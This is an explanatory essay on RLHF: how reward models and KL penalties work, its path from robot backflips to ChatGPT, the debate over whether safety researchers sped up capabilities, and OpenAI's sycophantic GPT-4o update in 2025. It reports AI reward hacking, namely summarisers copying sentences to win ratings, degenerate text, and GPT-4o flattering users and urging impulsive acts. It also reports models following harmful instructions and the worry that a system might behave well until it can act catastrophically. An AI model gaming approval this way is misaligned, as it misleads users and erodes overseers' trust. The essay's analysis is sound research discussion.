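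Whether the number of papers on catastrophic risk has grown depends on which topics are counted. Even if all 34 of Silva's safety papers from 2020 had addressed catastrophic risk, 2.7 percent of the 1,282 papers from 2025 would match that number. Papers on scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk fall below that share, at 1.3 percent over the six years. Adding scalable oversight, agent foundations and three papers on models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave raises the share to 8.3 percent. The increase is much larger if part of the interpretability work is also counted.

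Head counts are clearer evidence in favour of the larger field. The rough estimates rise from at most 30 people in 2015 to about 300 in 2022, and it seems very unlikely that they are wrong enough to hide a decline. People worried about dilution can still argue that a narrower label might have attracted even more of the right researchers, and head counts can't rule that out.

A better test would count the full-time equivalents working on catastrophic risk in each year since 2015, whatever they called their work. Judges would apply one definition to every year and read the papers, including preprints and company reports, without knowing who wrote them or whether they used the word "safety". If the total rose while their share of the field fell, the field would have become more mixed without losing the work that Anna cares about.

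The share would still matter when a majority decides, as on a grant panel or hiring committee. If 900 of the 1,000 researchers consider scheming far-fetched, the other 100 may struggle to get money to study it from an "AI safety" fund. Funders could check this by comparing their acceptance rates for proposals on catastrophic risk and for other safety proposals that reviewers rated equally sound.

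## When safety research is commercially useful: learning from human preferences

Car makers would buy Ben's fog detector whatever they thought about extinction, because a car that misses pedestrians is a bad product. Much of the work that the engineering framing encourages is commercially useful in the same way, because it starts with a system that doesn't do what its designer wants. Customers usually want roughly the same thing as the designer, so a method that fixes the failure also makes the system easier to sell. A company may then spend far more on the research than any safety fund could.

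The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worried about advanced AI, made it work with modern neural networks in 2017. Five years later OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and some people in AI safety argued that the work had sped up progress toward the kind of AI those researchers worried about.

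### Comparisons, a reward model and a penalty

Suppose a company has a language model that can continue any text, and wants it to answer questions well. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, just as nobody could write one for a tidy office with the vase intact. But people can usually tell which of two answers is better. So the company has the model write two answers, A and B, to the same question, and asks a rater to pick the better one. It repeats this thousands of times.

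The company then trains a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score $r$. The scores have to explain the raters' choices. The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50 percent. If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 percent of raters should choose A. A difference of 2 points gives about 88 percent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes that Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

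Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chooses A and 1.31 when the rater chooses B, so surprising choices move the scores more. Raters also make careless mistakes, even when the better answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people choose at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the predicted probability of choosing A from 73 percent to about 71 percent.

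In the last step, the language model practises. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. There is a catch, because the reward model has learned only from the kind of text that the original model writes, and its scores for anything very different are unreliable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model:

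$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an answer scores 2 points and $\pi$ is 20 times as likely as $\rho$ to give it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 20 \approx 0.3$, which leaves a reward of 1.7.

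When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty while training a model to write cheerfully, the model produced strings of words such as "Love this ride instantly". *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story about another OpenAI model that was trained too hard on positive sentiment. Wedding parties turned out to be the most positive subject, and the model wrote about one whatever the prompt.

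The penalty doesn't stop the model from exaggerating raters' preferences. In theory, a fully trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to $\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give an honest answer or a flattering one, and 55 percent of raters choose the flattering one. That corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives the flattering answer $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$ times as often as the honest one, or 88 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues found that real training can stop well short of this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

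### From a backflip to ChatGPT

Christiano and colleagues began with simulated robots and video games. In their best-known experiment, they taught a one-legged robot to do backflips by comparing pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. It was not clear how anyone could have written a reward function for this by hand.

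They also tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the system. With 700 human comparisons, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 comparisons the system learned something on most of them. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

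Much of the paper is about cost. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, and Christiano and colleagues calculated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, close to the $25 of computing that an Atari experiment needed. People had trained machines on human ratings before, but mostly in much simpler settings. The new result was that human feedback could be cheap enough to train modern systems.

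The learned reward could also go wrong, much as the reward in Amodei's boat race did. When the system collected all its comparisons at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the game Pong but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

Two years later Ziegler, the engineer who had chosen OpenAI over MIRI, and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Raters picked the best of four ways to continue a passage from a book. After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, raters preferred its writing to the original model's 88 percent of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86 percent when it was vivid description.

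Summaries went less well. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences because that is a fast way to check that a summary is accurate.

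One night, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The model was now rewarded for low ratings, so it learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

A follow-up in 2020 improved the summaries until the method seemed ready for products, and part of the team began to apply it to OpenAI's commercial models. The result was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine of its answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yielded from 6 comparisons (for four answers)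 to 36 (for nine).

Raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Trained raters agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons, which roughly limits how well a reward model could predict a new rater's choices. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model predicted them correctly about 70 percent of the time.

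OpenAI used about 65 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work) to train the largest model on examples and then with reinforcement learning, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. In raters' judgment, this improved the model more than making it a hundred times larger had, which gave companies a strong commercial reason to use the method.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, combining a model of this kind with a free chat window. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to a February 2023 Reuters report quoted in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

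### What the researchers said they were doing

Christiano and colleagues stated their interest in safety early on. They connected the difficulty of writing reward functions with fears that AI systems would pursue objectives people don't share, citing both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They thought a way to communicate real objectives to machines would be a significant step towards addressing those fears. But they opened the paper by saying that reinforcement learning, which had worked mainly on tasks with a clear score, could have much more impact if it didn't need one.

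Ziegler and colleagues likewise wrote that the work mattered "both from a capability and safety perspective". Ouyang and colleagues were franker about superintelligence than "Concrete Problems" had been, admitting that improving current models does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They cited Bostrom again. They defended the approach with Amodei's argument about experimental feedback, and added that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems include RLHF.

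Ouyang and colleagues also treated commercial appeal as a merit. An "alignment tax" is whatever performance a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. InstructGPT had one, since RLHF made it worse at several standard language tests, though they recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training. They argued that developers might reject a method with a high alignment tax and use more capable but unaligned models instead. By this argument, a safety method that makes money is better than one that doesn't, because companies will use it.

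Christiano explained his motives more fully in 2023. He had written about the approach since 2015, because he thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate what it does and train it to do things they rate highly. He expected the simple version to have problems with powerful systems, because people can't always judge consequences and a system might behave well only until it had a chance to do something catastrophic. He wanted researchers to work on those problems. But before 2017, he recalled, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to weren't interested, because they assumed that training on human judgements would be too expensive to work at all.

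Christiano considered using simulated feedback to show that it wouldn't be, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. The backflip was therefore partly a demonstration for sceptical colleagues. Christiano wrote this account six years later, in his own defence, but it fits the 2017 paper's emphasis on money and time.

### Would someone else have done it?

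Some people in AI safety thought RLHF research had done more harm than good. One of them argued with Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, saying that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities.

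Christiano had written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, because OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary people instead of software developers, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have achieved a very similar effect by having the model imitate good conversations.

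Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it, a figure Christiano could accept. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. The commenter guessed eight to sixteen weeks, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano thought that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These are guesses, and the commenter worried even more about drawing Google and Microsoft into a race, which estimates in weeks don't measure.

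The main disagreement was about what would have happened if people worried about safety had not worked on RLHF. Their work did little harm if companies would have reached the same products at nearly the same time anyway, either through imitation learning or by inventing RLHF themselves, but it may have sped up commercial AI considerably if a good chatbot needed RLHF and nobody else was about to develop it.

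In Ouyang and colleagues' results, RLHF improved substantially on imitation alone. Raters preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time to a model that had only imitated the contractors' examples, which corresponds to a difference of 1 in reward. The comparison doesn't show how many customers RLHF added, and it understates what imitation can do. According to other commenters, OpenAI trained a later model, text-davinci-002, to imitate the outputs that reviewers had rated highest, and used full RLHF on its successor, text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons of those two that suggested "real but modest" differences, though OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

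Christiano's critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence that imitation was no substitute for RLHF. Microsoft was rumoured to have trained Sydney without RLHF, and in February 2023 the chatbot behaved so aggressively towards users that the critic called it "economically unviable". But someone else pointed out that Sydney repeated itself more than other models trained without RLHF, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

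It is even harder to say who else would have developed the method. The critic noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had built their own RLHF systems by the time of ChatGPT, and that much of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something just as good. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and Schulman had indeed co-written "Concrete Problems". By 2022, people concerned about safety had worked on language models at OpenAI for so long that it was hard to find anyone there whose work could show what would have happened without them.

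The academic literature offers better evidence. Christiano and colleagues cited about a dozen earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, going back to 2011. In 2019, while Ziegler's team was working on summaries, Böhm and colleagues were also learning a reward from human evaluations of summaries and optimising it with reinforcement learning. So somebody would very probably have found the idea. But these papers don't show when a company would have paid for contractors and engineers to turn it into a product, which is what affects the speed of commercial AI.

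Another commenter thought Christiano's work had achieved nothing if RLHF would have happened anyway, and had sped up dangerous technology if it wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something earlier matters even if it would eventually happen. Earlier work can also speed up safety research and dangerous technology by different amounts. Suppose, with invented dates, that his work gave safety researchers the method in 2017 instead of 2021, but brought ChatGPT forward by only two months. They would have gained four years to work on the harder problems and lost two months.

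But Christiano conceded that he may not have used those years well. He had hoped to move quickly to more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He expected these to start working with fairly small language models, but he was off by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work did poorly even with GPT-3. He thought the best argument against the value of the early research was that people could have waited for larger models and worked on something else in the meantime. This seems to me more damaging than the point about speed, because it reduces the benefit that was supposed to outweigh the downside.

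The concession also shows that this kind of research is hard to time, since nobody knew in 2017 how large a model the later methods would need.

Critics also said that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to stop behaviour that looks bad to raters but not bad behaviour that looks fine to them. Christiano agreed that some bad behaviour looks fine, but noted that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with weak raters whose judgements better-informed people then check. He also thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. The copied summaries of 2019 support both sides. Raters rated them highly, so anyone who looked only at the ratings would have missed the problem, but the researchers found it by reading the summaries.

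### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

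OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI also noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that in some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

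The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while, but none of its tests before release measured it. The company released the update because users' reactions were positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

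Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines this kind of sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by exploiting quirks of the people who judge the answers. It is a form of reward hacking in which the reward is a person's opinion. The invented example of 55 percent of raters choosing flattery illustrates how a slight preference among raters can be enough to encourage it. Making models larger won't necessarily fix the problem, since Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to flatter more.

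Three years earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had warned of a version of this danger, in which a customer wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, even though those people may not want that. OpenAI was now in that customer's position. Willison (2025), a blogger who covers AI, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery only if users soon tire of it.

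This case supports both sides of the argument about hidden problems. As the critics feared, approval had hidden a fault from OpenAI's tests. But the fault became obvious within days, and OpenAI then added tests for flattery and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. More subtle flattery might have taken much longer to notice.

### How companies use preferences now

By 2025, human comparisons were only one part of training. OpenAI described training a model first to imitate good answers, written by people or other models, and then through reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The relative weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour, so a company can change a model's character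 without changing any of the signals themselves.

Researchers have also found ways to do without a separate reward model, and *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several. The best known is direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. It relies on the formula for a fully trained model. If such a model gives an answer more often than the original model did, the answer must have had a high reward, so developers can infer the reward from the two models' probabilities. They can then put that into the preference formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, uses a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable instead of comparisons, and developers can collect these labels with a thumbs-up button.

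These methods make preference training simpler, and so easier for any company to adopt, but the training still depends on what people happen to approve of.

### Which problems got the staff

RLHF attracted people and computing power on a scale that had been rare in safety research. The 2017 paper had six authors, the 2019 paper had eight, and the InstructGPT paper had twenty, with about 40 contractors also working on the project. Author counts are a crude measure of growth, but Christiano's history of the project also describes how the effort to put RLHF into products grew into a separate team at OpenAI.

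Many of the later arrivals may well have done this work anyway. Someone who joined a company in 2023 to make its chatbot more helpful had a good salary and an interesting problem, and didn't need to hear about AI safety to take the job. If she calls her work alignment, a head count of alignment researchers may include her, and her employer can present a more helpful chatbot as progress on safety, which may be safetywashing. Christiano himself warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

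The commercial setting also affected what the InstructGPT team worked on. Most of its prompts came from OpenAI's customers. When a user asked for something harmful, the training put helpfulness first, and Ouyang and colleagues left the harder design decisions for later. They thought perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that the models usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. The team at first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. It kept other questions, including whether the answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

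These choices were reasonable for a first product, and the paper reports them openly. But they all prioritised failures that a customer would notice. Christiano was most enthusiastic about problems of another kind, including failures too rare to appear in training, answers that people can't check (scalable oversight, one of the five problems from 2016), and models that seem to have information they don't report. In 2021 he left OpenAI to return to theory.

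A working product can still lead people to such problems. Christiano argued that warnings about speculative RLHF failures don't move most audiences if nobody has yet built RLHF or seen it fail. After April 2025, people could explain how a system can learn to please its overseers instead of serving them by pointing to a model that millions had used. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix the model's flattery, which had become, in Willison's words, "a big story".

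That reason applied only when people noticed the problem. A company may never lose a customer because its chatbot gave a persuasive wrong answer to a question nobody can check. Christiano advised researchers in 2019 to look for problems of this kind, and anyone who works on them will probably have to find funding elsewhere.
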